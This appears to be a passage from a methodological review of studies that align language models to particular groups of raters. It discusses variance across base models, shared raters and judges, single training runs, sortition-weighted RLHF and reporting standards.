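A team that used only Qwen3 could have concluded that liberal feedback improves general knowledge, and a team that used only Wizard-Vicuna-7B could have concluded the opposite. Averaging over base models can remove such misleading gaps. Over all seven, the average gap is −0.1 points, with a standard deviation of 2.0. The limited number of questions could by itself produce a standard deviation of about 2 points, so these figures do not show how large σ_R is.

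### What the seven base models share

Adding base models does not average out the peculiarities of the participants, because in each demographic contrast all seven models learned from the same people. The study had 138 Black participants who each rated five responses, so each arm of the ethnicity contrast could use at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness. If these participants were unusually lenient, all seven models trained on their ratings would reflect it. The results are therefore better evidence about these particular label sets than about what another sample of Black or White participants would produce.

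The seven base models also shared the same test prompts and judge, so any bias in the judge toward one arm's style would remain in the average. The base models are not a random sample either. Three belong to the Llama 3 series, two are versions of Wizard-Vicuna, and all seven had weakened or removed safety restrictions. Their results may be more alike than those of seven unrelated models, and the effects might be smaller in a model that already has strong safety training.

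### Runs, items and error bars

| | Huang and colleagues | Ali and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between arms | Public or developer constitution | Group of raters, rating scale, handling of disagreement, or training method |
| Base models | 1 | 7 |
| Runs per arm | 1 | 1 on each base model |
| Evaluation items | 500 human choices per pair of models for the Elo ratings | 1,000 questions for MMLU; number of toxicity and emotional awareness prompts not stated |
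| Error bars | ± on Elo ratings, not defined in the main text | 95% intervals for effects averaged over base models |
| New participants for a repeat | None | None |

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) compares two other ways of using a group's input. Both start from a pool of raters that does not represent the public. "Hard Panel" draws a smaller, representative panel by lottery and trains only on its preferences. "Soft Panel" keeps all the raters and weights each by the probability of being drawn. Sana, Wu and Wells tested both on Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and judged them against a 75-clause constitution from a separate, representative US panel.

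The Hard Panel method depends on a lottery, and another draw would give different training data. Measuring this variation would require drawing several panels and training a model on each. The Soft Panel method avoids it, and Sana and colleagues prove that its training objective equals the average Hard Panel objective over all possible draws. The Soft Panel model still depends on who was in the original pool and on the training seed. Because the proof covers only the objectives, the model may not behave like the average of many Hard Panel models.

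*Beyond Marginal Distributions* evaluates OpinionGPT, a set of eleven LoRA adapters, each trained on text written by one demographic group. Each group has only one adapter, so a gap between the liberal and conservative adapters is measured from a single pair of training runs. The main comparison, between fine-tuning and prompting, averages over ten separately trained adapters, one per group, which makes it less sensitive to one unusual run.

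Current reporting advice does not address this problem directly. Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard under which researchers would describe the people whose preferences they used, how they collected those preferences and how they obtained the model's answers. Researchers who make claims about subgroups would also report the number of people in each group and the uncertainty of the results. A study with one run per arm could meet these requirements without showing how much its results would change after retraining.
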